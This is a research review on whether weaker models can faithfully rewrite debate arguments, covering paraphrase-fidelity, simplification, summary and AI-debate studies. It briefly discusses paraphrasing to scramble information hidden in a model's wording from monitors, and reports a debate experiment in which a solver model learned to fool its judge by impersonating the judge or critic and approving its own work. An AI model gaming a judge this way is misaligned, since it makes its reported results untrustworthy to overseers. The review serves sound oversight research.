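Changing the model that writes the opening moves the result by about 3 points at most, while changing the model that finishes the solution moves it by about 32. The smallest model gained less than 2 points from an opening by QwQ-32B rather than its own, even though it had solved these problems before. The first 30% of a solution may not contain much help, and the tampering probably hid some of it. Still, the table fits Li and Goyal's finding that good reasoning from another model does little to raise a weak model above its own level.

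### Answering questions about a text

Finding a mistake in a finished argument is closer to a rewriter's job than completing an unfinished one, because the reader has the whole text. Von Recum and colleagues ran 18 models on BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark in which a model reads a chain of reasoning and must find the first wrong step. The reasoning needs no expertise and covers matching brackets, sorting words, simple arithmetic, logical deduction and tracking objects as people swap them.

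OpenAI's o3 found the first wrong step 64% to 92% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 7% to 55% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 17% to 62% for the older GPT-4, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Such reasoning can make a large difference. On word sorting, the version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons first located 50.8% of the errors, compared with 2.8% for the version that doesn't.

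These results show that some models read simple reasoning too loosely to check it. The same models might still restate it well, because a rewriter doesn't have to find errors, and a faithful one would reproduce them. But a model that can't tell which step is wrong may also miss a change that its own wording makes to a step, so it would be sensible to let a rewriter reason before it writes.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on single sentences with clauses nested inside one another, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. At the sixth level of complexity, a Claude model answered 18.0% of the hard questions about plausible sentences correctly without reasoning first and 58.8% with it. On easy questions, reasoning raised its score by 48.9 points for implausible sentences but only 13.7 for plausible ones. This suggests that, without reasoning,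 the model was guessing from what usually happens in the world. However, Gemini and DeepSeek models showed the reverse pattern.

If a rewriter guesses in this way, it will do the most damage to arguments with surprising conclusions, such as the kidney-stone argument. The misrendered version, in which each treatment suits a different size of stone, is probably closer to what most readers would expect. This is speculation, because a nested sentence is very different from an expert argument.

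### How faithful the paraphrases are

The best direct evidence on fidelity also comes from von Recum and colleagues. In their main experiment, they took correct traces from nine reasoning models, cut each one at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and altered the text before the cut in one of seven ways. One alteration paraphrased all of that text. The others changed only the last step, for instance by adding a false fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The original model then continued the altered trace.

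Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases. Its instructions, close to those a neutral rewriter would get, were to use different words, preserve every piece of information, keep the steps in order and leave no logical gaps. As a check, GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases in each subject with their originals and judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic.

These are good scores for long texts. If a typical mathematics trace has 20 steps that fail independently, a score of 93% for the whole trace means each step survives about 99.6% of the time. In the earlier example of a 20-step argument on the correct side, rewriting broke even when 98.8% of steps survived.

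Von Recum and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and concluded that science traces are easier to paraphrase because they mostly apply standard formulas. Mathematics and logic traces contain more intricate arguments, and paraphrasing sometimes lost or changed their finer points. A sophistication penalty would require this pattern, in which fidelity falls as arguments become more intricate. However, the difference between 2 and 8 failures in 100 could easily be chance, and one model made all the judgements.

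GPT-5.1 checked whether the two traces contained logically equivalent steps, but a paraphrase can pass that test and still change how sure the writer sounds. In one of the published examples, a model working on a puzzle about a two-digit number writes it as 10*a* + *b*, then suggests that "maybe there's a simpler way" that avoids splitting it into digits. The paraphrase keeps the same mathematics but turns this tentative thought into a decision to use the whole number "for simplicity".

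The researchers measured this by having a model classify sentences by whether they expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share that did was 0.153 in untouched traces (about one sentence in seven), 0.068 in the paraphrased text, and 0.076 in the text the models went on to write. The models had adopted the more confident style of the paraphrased text.

In this experiment, a model told to keep every piece of information still removed more than half of the sentences suggesting that earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant, such as "Wait, is that correct?". A neutral rewriter told to keep each claim's degree of certainty might also fail to do so. But debaters would normally delete sentences that question their earlier reasoning before submitting an argument. Ordinary qualifications like "probably" or "in patients under 60" matter more in a debate. Paraphrasing may remove those too,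 but the experiment didn't count them.

### What paraphrasing does to accuracy

Most of the models recovered from most of the alterations. Von Recum and colleagues report that paraphrasing lowered accuracy the most consistently of the seven, even though another alteration inserted a made-up theorem. This finding rests on the mathematics problems. In science and logic, paraphrasing caused only small dips for some models, and irrelevant insertions did more harm. Paraphrasing was also the only alteration that changed the whole trace up to the cut. Because the experiment compared rewording many steps with spoiling one, it doesn't show that wording matters more than truth.

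The researchers suggest that doubt helps a model catch its own mistakes, so removing it makes the model finish too soon. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less after a paraphrase than they had originally. The other two wrote more than three times as much, though one of them did that after every kind of alteration. To test the idea, the researchers added the word "Wait" after the altered text on the logic problems. This raised the share of problems that a model got right in most attempts by 3.0 percentage points when the first 10% of a trace was paraphrased, and by 0.2 points when the first 90% was. So doubt probably plays a part, at least early in a trace.

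Another explanation is that paraphrasing moves the text away from the style a model normally writes in. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect altered traces, and these identified paraphrased traces with up to 99.6% accuracy. In an informal test that also supports this explanation, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide its reasoning into labelled blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 7%.

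Von Recum and colleagues' results can't show whether the drop came from unfamiliar style or the loss of doubt. If the cause was unfamiliar style, the drop has little bearing on debate, because a judge is reading someone else's argument anyway and has no train of thought for the rewriter to disrupt. The loss of doubt would matter more, because a judge who reads two confident restatements may look less hard for mistakes in either, which would help the side with the wrong answer.

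Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call a model's reasoning "paraphrase invariant" if the model behaves and performs about the same when a paraphraser rewrites every intermediate piece of it. They report no new measurements and consider it unclear how far current models meet this standard. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording can moderately reduce performance in models not trained to cope with it. Results look much better for models that have had such training.

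### Training on paraphrased reasoning

The training experiments instead tested for information hidden in a model's choice of words or formatting. A model could in principle use a numbered list for one conclusion and bullet points for another. Paraphrasing should scramble any such code. If a model learns just as well from paraphrased traces as from the originals, the useful content was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

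Anthropic ran this test on Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) introduced as the company's most capable model at the time. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that document, training on original and paraphrased traces gave almost identical accuracy in mathematics, between 86.4% and 86.6%, while training on empty traces gave 16.3%. The paraphrases kept nearly everything that made the reasoning useful for training.

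In an earlier version of the experiment, researchers took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them in a standard style. They then trained one copy of the base model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it learned to reason at length) on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Again, the two models had very similar accuracy.

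Claude 3.5 Sonnet's paraphrases contain clear errors. One original trace correctly finds that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then pauses to double-check. The paraphrase replaces the pause with a flat statement that the result was wrong. Another trace includes a remark that the problem was being made too complicated, which the paraphrase also turns into a statement that the work was wrong. The same stock sentence appears in several places, so the cause may be the instruction to use a standard style. A neutral rewriter has a similar instruction.

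A debate judge who reads in a paraphrase that a correct calculation is wrong might well decide for the other side. The same error hardly matters in training, because the trained model never has to rely on any particular paraphrase. It learns a general way of working from thousands of examples, then writes its own reasoning on new problems. Errors that don't follow a harmful pattern can largely cancel out, and the base model is already good enough at mathematics that some of them have little effect. Accuracy after training therefore measures whether the paraphrases are useful as a collection, and doesn't show whether each one is right, which debate requires.

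The researchers also removed the paraphrases most likely to be bad by dropping any pair in which the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original. This removed about 10% of the traces. When they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase traces in separate chunks and skipped this filter, accuracy after training was slightly worse. A debate can't drop one argument in ten because the rewrite was the wrong length, but a large change in length would be a useful warning sign.

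The researchers first tried a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but gave up because they had great difficulty getting it to paraphrase a long text at all. If the weakest models tend to fail this openly, the riskier rewriters are those just capable enough to produce fluent text.

Sheffield and colleagues note that a weak paraphraser may miss important things, while a copy of the model under suspicion may cooperate with it. Neutral rewriting faces the same dilemma. But their paraphraser is meant to remove anything a human couldn't interpret, and they suggest it might replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one. A neutral rewriter has to keep every figure, even those it can't make sense of, so it can't offer the same protection against hidden messages.

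### Only the easy cases

Each of the paraphrasing experiments mostly covers arguments that the paraphraser could probably follow, which limits what they can show about the capability gap.

Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine of their models had solved, because they wanted any later mistake to result from their alterations. But the smallest of the nine has 1.5 billion parameters, so even a very small reasoning model could solve every problem in the set. The paraphraser has 32 billion parameters. It isn't trained to reason at length, and the researchers didn't test whether it could solve the problems itself, but it probably understood most of what it read.

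The training experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept only traces that ended in a correct answer, which also favours easier problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could probably follow most of the mathematics in these traces, but it still introduced errors. The 92% to 98% figures from von Recum and colleagues are therefore best read as the fidelity of a competent paraphraser on material it can mostly follow.

In the experiments on following, Li and Goyal deliberately chose problems that the weaker model couldn't solve, so their test has a real capability gap, but they measured answers rather than restatements. The paraphrasing experiments measured restatements but lacked that gap. A study could do both by choosing problems with Li and Goyal's rule and scoring restatements with GPT-5.1's type of comparison.

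The figures known so far don't settle whether rewriting helps. In the survival model, when the wrong side's argument survives 95% of the time, the correct side's has to survive about 78% of the time for rewriting to break even. Suppose a rewriter preserves 93% of the correct arguments it can follow. If it can follow only half of the correct side's arguments, it would need to preserve about 64% of the rest to break even. If it can follow none of them, it would need to preserve about 78%. A rewriter that copies carefully might easily meet either requirement, but one that overrules steps it doesn't understand, as Li and Goyal's models often did, might meet neither.

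One side of every debate argues for a wrong answer, but because these experiments selected correct traces, they contain almost no paraphrases of such arguments. A rewriter could damage these arguments too, which would help the judge. But a model that tends to write coherent proofs might instead repair them, by filling in a missing step or replacing a false premise with a similar true one. The judge would then read a better case for the wrong answer than the debater had made.

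## Scored rewrites of specialist texts and summaries by smaller models in products

In the paraphrasing experiments, the paraphraser could probably understand the text, and models did most of the checking. Researchers who study how models simplify and summarise specialist texts use harder material and often have people check the results. But these tasks require a model to cut or replace technical content, while a neutral rewriter has to keep all the content and change only the style, so the error rates are probably higher than a neutral rewriter's would be. These rates still help show whether models lose more content when the source is harder and whether stronger models lose less.

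### What simplified texts leave out

In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simplify the abstracts of 104 medical trials for lay readers. Three linguistics students who had worked with medical texts before compared the simplified versions with the originals, with two students assigned to each abstract. They imagined a patient who wanted to understand the trial, and wherever the simplified version lacked something this patient might want to know, they wrote a question and answer to supply it. They wrote 1,000 pairs, or about five per student for each abstract.

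The pairs covered two kinds of flattening. About 74% dealt with information that GPT-4 had kept but made too vague, and 26% with information it had dropped. In one trial, arm-cranking exercise improved "brachial artery endothelial function" more when patients also received electrical muscle stimulation in their legs. GPT-4 wrote that the combination can improve "arm function". The researchers had measured how far the arm's main artery widens, but most readers of the simplified version would think of strength or movement. GPT-4 also left out that the finding covered both single sessions and repeated training.

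Methods sections accounted for 41.7% of the pairs and Conclusions for only 3.5%. Trienes and colleagues think this is because Methods sections are more technical. That would support the idea that models lose more when the source is harder, but Methods sections also tend to be longer, and these shares don't adjust for length. Either way, the pattern is bad for debate, because a judge would receive a clear conclusion and only a vague account of the evidence for it. Reasons and results made up about a quarter of what GPT-4 dropped completely, compared with under 5% of what it made vague.

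These figures depend on what the annotators thought a patient would care about, and the two annotators of each abstract agreed only moderately on which sentences had lost information. A debate judge would need different details, and perhaps more of them. Trienes and colleagues also found that models were unreliable at detecting the lost information, so a second model assigned to check the rewriter's work may miss omissions.

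Some losses of meaning are too small for a layperson to notice. In *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions*, Vehomäki and Kaski (2026) had GPT-4o simplify 40 short descriptions of software security flaws. Twelve people with some security expertise judged whether each version was easier to read and whether it kept the meaning. Only five passed. A single objection on either point was enough to fail a text, so the other 35 did not necessarily contain errors, but preserving meaning caused the most disagreement.

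In one description, GPT-4o rounded the version number 4.3000000025 to 4.3. A model that knows little about software might well do the same to simplify the text, but an exact version number can decide an argument, as in the earlier debate about a software change. GPT-4o also returned nothing for some sentences, including one about a victim having to open a malicious file. Vehomäki and Kaski suspect that its safety filters were the cause. A rewriter with similar filters could fail in debates about security or biology, perhaps for only one side.

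### Whether stronger models make fewer errors

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models of different strengths on questions about 24 specialist papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. For each paper, three experts from a group of seven, in fields such as oncology and virology, answered the same questions. The study compared 75 written answers from each model with the experts' answers, and checked anything the model had added against the source paper.

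| Model | Points the experts made and the model omitted | Distorted or invented points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 |

The weaker models (Flash and Nano) omitted about as much as the stronger ones, but only the weaker ones distorted anything, and only in answers about methodology. GPT-5 Nano misread a two-by-two table, confused the spread of a cancer with how common it was, and wrongly stated that a study lacked appropriate controls, calling this a critical flaw.

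If this pattern holds for rewriting, a capability gap would mainly cause misrendering, which did the most damage in the kidney-stone example. The evidence is thin, though, because GPT-5 Nano's seven distortions are four distinct errors, some of them repeated, and because answering questions about a paper is a different task from restating it. Overall, GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, so a good average score can hide this kind of error.

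Size is a poor guide to fidelity when the models come from different developers. *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small 3 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on simplifying biomedical abstracts that already had human-written simplifications. On BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, Mistral matched the human versions at 0.91, while Qwen scored 0.89. Mistral also kept more of the original vocabulary than either Qwen or the human writers.

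But no expert counted the errors in these texts, and similarity scores can miss serious ones. The misrendered kidney-stone argument uses nearly the same words as a faithful version, so it would probably score well. Outright failures are easier to count, and the study reports that on one set of abstracts, about 15% of Mistral's attempts did not produce a usable, correctly formatted text.

Vehomäki and Kaski also tested a much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, again using only automatic measures. The original security descriptions contained 2.6 named technical terms on average, compared with 1.65 in GPT-4o's versions and 1.33 in Gemma's. When they gave Gemma explanations of the terms from a database, its versions contained 2.85, and its scores for preserving meaning rose to about GPT-4o's level or above. But these versions were no easier to read than the originals, a poor result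 for simplification. A neutral rewriter doesn't have to make texts easier to read, so a glossary might help it more.

### Newer models that overgeneralise

A model can also lose meaning by making a claim too broad. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people in the study, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

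In one trial, a weekly injection of dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

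The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had broad conclusions. It shows how many summaries had a broad conclusion when the researchers asked only for a summary, and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
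| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Newer models mostly did worse. Some of these comparisons are unreliable, because the researchers used several of the newer models through chat websites with unknown settings, and settings had a large effect. But they ran both Llama models the same way, and the newer one drew broad conclusions far more often. The same is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The number of broad conclusions also rose with each version of Claude, although no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts.

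Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be responsible, since the people who rate models' answers may prefer confident and widely applicable ones. If so, a more capable rewriter would not necessarily be more faithful. But all ten models are now old, and the trend may not have continued. ChatGPT-4.5 already did better than ChatGPT-4o.

The need to cut doesn't fully explain why models broaden conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at 100 full medical articles that had expert-written summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts had to cut too, yet broad conclusions were not significantly more common in their summaries than in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

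It is harder to tell whether models distort difficult texts more. GPT-4 Turbo added 30 broad conclusions to the 100 medical abstracts but only three to another 100 from general science journals. However, 88 of the science abstracts already had broad conclusions, which left little room for more.

This kind of error could produce a sophistication penalty even if the rewriter treats both sides alike. In the kidney-stone example, the correct reply depends on conditions and the simple argument has none, so removing conditions damages only the reply. Broadening a careful claim can also make it easier to attack. If a debater argues that a drug worked for 26 weeks and the rewriter calls the drug safe and effective, the opponent can attack that claim just by mentioning a side effect.

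### When the model only has to change the style

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to neutral rewriting, because its models revised texts without having to shorten or simplify them. Twelve models, given various instructions, rewrote 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then tracked what had happened to each claim in the original paragraphs.

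When told only to polish the paragraph, none of the models added unsupported caveats at a higher rate than the authors had. In a test of six models, polishing weakened or narrowed between 3% and 11% of claims and reversed almost none. In a separate test, three recent models polished the same text three times in a row and retracted at most 0.6% of the claims.

The results changed when the instruction was to make the paragraph hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra, the newest GPT model in the test, softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, compared with 15% and 0.2% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8%. Newer models again did worse, but only within the GPT series and only when the task gave them reason to check the claims. After one round in which the model reviewed the paragraph before rewriting it, the original claim that "this network has better stability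 properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

Asking for accuracy backfired in both studies, though in opposite directions. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning review. It added about 80% as many unsupported caveats as when it was asked to prepare for review, and made just as many retractions. A rewriter told to "be accurate" may start to judge whether the argument is true. It would be safer to ask only for a change of style and to list what must stay the same.

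Some of GPT-6 Astra's changes were improvements. Two PhD students compared 58 claims with the full papers, choosing mostly claims that the tracking model had marked as retracted. GPT-6 Astra had changed 48 of them, and the students agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. If wrong arguments contain more exaggerations than correct ones, a rewriter that corrected exaggerations might help a debate judge, but it would then be acting as a second judge.

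The 3% to 11% range is probably the best available estimate of how often a capable model weakens a claim when it should change only the style. The original paragraphs contain about six claims each, so if the errors are independent, 17% to 50% of arguments that long would have at least one weakened claim. Most of those arguments would probably still work. In the earlier example with 20 steps, the benefit and harm of rewriting were equal when 98.8% of the steps survived. If 3% of claims were weakened, rewriting would do net harm in that example only if more than 40% of the weakened claims no longer supported the next step. If 11% were weakened, that threshold would fall to 11%.

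This estimate is probably too low for debate. It leaves out claims that became stronger, as happens when a model drops a "may" or a "probably", which models may do often. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words became 22.8% less common in the abstracts of machine-learning papers once language models were in wide use, although other changes in the field could have caused some of that drop. Polishing also lets a model leave good sentences alone, while a neutral rewriter has to reword almost everything so that the two sides sound alike. Finally, the models in this test could probably follow most of the paragraphs. The experiment didn't measure a capability gap, so it can't show how much faster claims weaken when the rewriter doesn't understand the text.

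### How rewording affects a model judge

Rewriting can change a model judge's verdict even if it preserves the meaning. In *(Dis)improved?!*, Anschütz, Damaratskaya and colleagues (2025) had language models classify news texts by topic or sentiment before and after automatic simplification. Simplification usually lowered accuracy on English texts, in the worst case by about 20 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly labelled a report that a plant "operates on full capacity" as neutral, but labelled it as positive after a simplifier changed "operates" to "works".

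One of the researchers checked 216 of the simplified texts and found that the correct label had changed in only nine, so lost meaning can't explain most of the mistakes. But the largest drops came from an older simplifier, built for medical texts, that also changed the content. When GPT-4o-mini did the simplifying, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.5 points on the sentiment task. Llama 3.1 70B lost 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini lost 0.7, and either drop could be due to chance. Using a good rewriter and a strong judge would probably avoid most of the problem. In a debate, the rewriter rewords both sides, so some of the effect should also cancel out.

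If the rewriter adds caveats to only one side, their effect wouldn't cancel out. Liao and colleagues had two models review paragraphs from the most defensive kind of revision, then removed only the unsupported caveats and had the models review the paragraphs again. The average overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10, though the cuts may also have removed some useful content. In a separate sample of 60 such caveats, the human annotators agreed that 36 added nothing new for a careful reader.

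People reacted differently. Four PhD students rated how certain the authors sounded at 3.4 out of 5 after GPT-6 Astra's defensive revision and 4.4 after simple polishing, and they found the defensive revision harder to read. A rewriter that hedges an argument it can't follow might therefore make it more attractive to a model judge and less convincing to a human one. Neither study involved a debate, but both are reasons to test a rewriter with the judge that will read its output.

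### Summaries of reasoning in products

Some companies already have one model summarize another's reasoning for millions of users. They have reasons not to show the full reasoning, since it can contain dangerous information and competitors can use it to train rival models.

Anthropic wrote in the 2025 system card for the first Claude 4 models that a smaller model summarised the longer reasoning traces, that only about 5% were long enough to need this, and that users saw the rest in full. A commenter quotes this statement in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, where other commenters noticed that the cards for some later models omitted it.

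In October 2025, Anthropic still gave developers the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to its current guide, *Thinking*, the visible reasoning of every Claude model is now a summary, and no setting reveals the original. On newer models, developers don't get even the summary unless they request it. A different model writes the summary, but the guide doesn't describe that model as smaller or weaker, so it isn't clear whether these summaries still involve a capability gap.

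Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no error rate with this claim. Google's equivalent guide for Gemini models, *Gemini thinking*, describes summaries as optional and sometimes empty. It does not specify which model writes them or how closely they follow the original reasoning.

The wide use of these summaries is weak evidence that weaker models can rewrite arguments well. Users mostly want the gist, so a summary can leave out a failed attempt or a routine calculation without misleading them, but a debate judge may need that calculation to check a step. Users also can't compare the summary with the original, so they would rarely notice a mistake that reads smoothly. The model that did the reasoning can't compare them either, because Anthropic doesn't pass the summary back to it. Debaters would have the same problem if they never saw their restated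 arguments.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that put "plain-language interpretations" next to excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because the excerpts were hard to read. Readers could check the interpretations against the excerpts they were able to understand. This may become harder, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that the reasoning of recent models is more difficult to monitor.

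Davies and Bearman propose five things that AI developers should disclose about their models' reasoning, including how readable it is and how well it reflects what the model computed. None of the five covers the fidelity of summaries, but the first would make it possible to measure by giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning traces. Several developers did something similar in early 2026, when they shared raw reasoning with the evaluation organisation METR for a pilot study. Subject experts with access to both the traces and the summaries could count how often a summary drops or changes a step, and check whether this happens more often on harder problems.

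## Debate experiments with weak judges and short arguments

A rewriter's errors matter in a debate only if they change the verdict. The closest evidence comes from experiments that altered what the judge read in other ways, by capping the length of arguments, leaving out an explanation or rewording one of the answers. Most of the results cover only the judge's overall performance, which can't distinguish a sophistication penalty from generally poor judging. The most useful figures are the few counts of correct solutions that the judge rejected.

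### Word limits on critiques

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both a solver, which wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which critiqued them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the remaining share, so the critic gained from a rejection even when the solution was correct.

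In early trials, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues warn that the limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error with enough depth and clarity.

It is hard to tell how much the word limits harmed the debates. Training went much the same way under all three limits and reached similar accuracy, so tripling the limit from 50 to 150 words made little difference. At 150 words, the critic mostly became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. Fifty words may be enough for most useful objections to solutions of problems like these, or the judge may have been unable to use a longer explanation. The limits didn't apply to the solutions, so a correct solution could be of any length and complexity.

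A short critique can make a detailed mathematical objection. In one published debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound for a related quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach that bound. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that a certain cubic equation has only one real root at this bound, but the problem requires three positive roots. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer.

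That objection is sophisticated, and the model that shortened it kept the point because it understood the argument. A weak rewriter might say that the equation has one real root but omit that three are required. The judge would then read a true statement with no obvious bearing on the answer.

Debate raised the solver's best accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% reached by training on verified answers. More importantly, debate kept accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained passages in which it posed as the judge or the critic, often approving its own work. A rewriter told to keep every claim would have to recognise that these passages aren't part of the argument.

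In a separate test with no critic, the solver had to write its solutions in numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. Neutral rewriting wouldn't cause this problem, because the debater finishes its reasoning before the rewriter starts.

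None of these results can show whether there is a sophistication penalty, because the researchers scored the judge with a single correlation that combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions, and they didn't split it by the difficulty of the solution.

### Judges who gain from a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested short arguments on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The share of human judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not improve.

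So people can learn something from a debate with 100 words per turn. But the task was structurally simple, as the researchers acknowledge, and its difficulty came from unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning. The correct arguments were therefore probably simple in most cases, and keeping turns short wouldn't weaken them much.

Results for model judges were mixed. Besides the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4, which could be due to chance, three other commercial models showed no significant change. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. These judges read the debaters' own words, so rewriting did not cause the decline. If a judge like Gemma had poor accuracy after rewriting, that would be only weak evidence that the rewriter was at fault.

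Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their experiment, a solver answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. When the judge was gpt-oss-20B, reviewers found that it had done real checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16% to 31% with one.

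In one of that judge's debates, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program did not have. A perfect restatement of the warning would not have helped, because the judge had the original and ignored it.

In the same study, Elasky and colleagues also compared how much two judges of different sizes depended on a critique when reading the same programming debates. The table uses macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

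| Judge | Answer alone | Answer and critic's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.801 | 0.847 |

With the critique, the smaller judge did as well as the larger one. If a rewriter made the critique useless, the smaller judge's performance would fall about four times as much as the larger judge's, or about twice as much with a simpler judge prompt. This complicates the theoretical point that a poor rewriter hurts weaker judges less. Very weak judges do lose little, since they gained nothing from the critic, but a judge loses a lot if it can check an objection it would not have found itself.

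### Panels of judges

Adding judges might help catch a rewriter's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* also had panels of three or seven model judges discuss each debate. The researchers told some judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and others to start with a false one. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed sides during the discussion.

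| Panel | Minority judge gave up the correct answer | Minority judge gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened in varied panels, though the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. The judges in varied panels had different personas as well as different models, so either difference could have caused the reversal.

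Majority pressure probably explains more of this than the complexity of the arguments, so the result isn't evidence of a sophistication penalty. But majority pressure could make such a penalty worse. Every judge on a panel would read the same restatement, so if it oversimplified an argument, it could mislead most of them at once. Any judge who still saw the point would then be in the minority and, in a panel of identical models, fairly likely to abandon it.

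### Correct solutions that judges reject

Elasky and colleagues provide the most relevant figures because they counted wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers separately. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw only the answer in some conditions and also read the solver's defence in others.

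The effect was largest when Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle answers from Claude Opus 4.6. When the judge saw only the answer, wrongful rejections made up 21.0% of all cases, which means it rejected about a third of the correct answers. When it also saw the solver's defence, wrongful rejections fell to 2.5% of all cases. But the defence also made wrong answers more convincing, and wrongful acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

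Each case has only one answer, which is either right or wrong, so these figures can also show what would happen if a rewriter ruined the defence of only one kind of answer. The table combines the error rates in this way to give the judge's accuracy. (The figures for Gemini 3 Flash are rougher, because some of the answers it judged differed between conditions.)

| Defences the judge can still use | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
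|---|---|---|
| Those of correct and wrong answers | 69.7% | 80.8% |
| Only those of correct answers | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Only those of wrong answers | 51.3% | 70.8% |
| None | 63.0% | 75.8% |

The pattern matches the survival model, for which the numbers had to be invented. Losing the correct side's explanation lowers accuracy the most, while losing only the wrong side's explanation raises it. Losing both also lowers accuracy here, because the explanations helped correct answers more than wrong ones.

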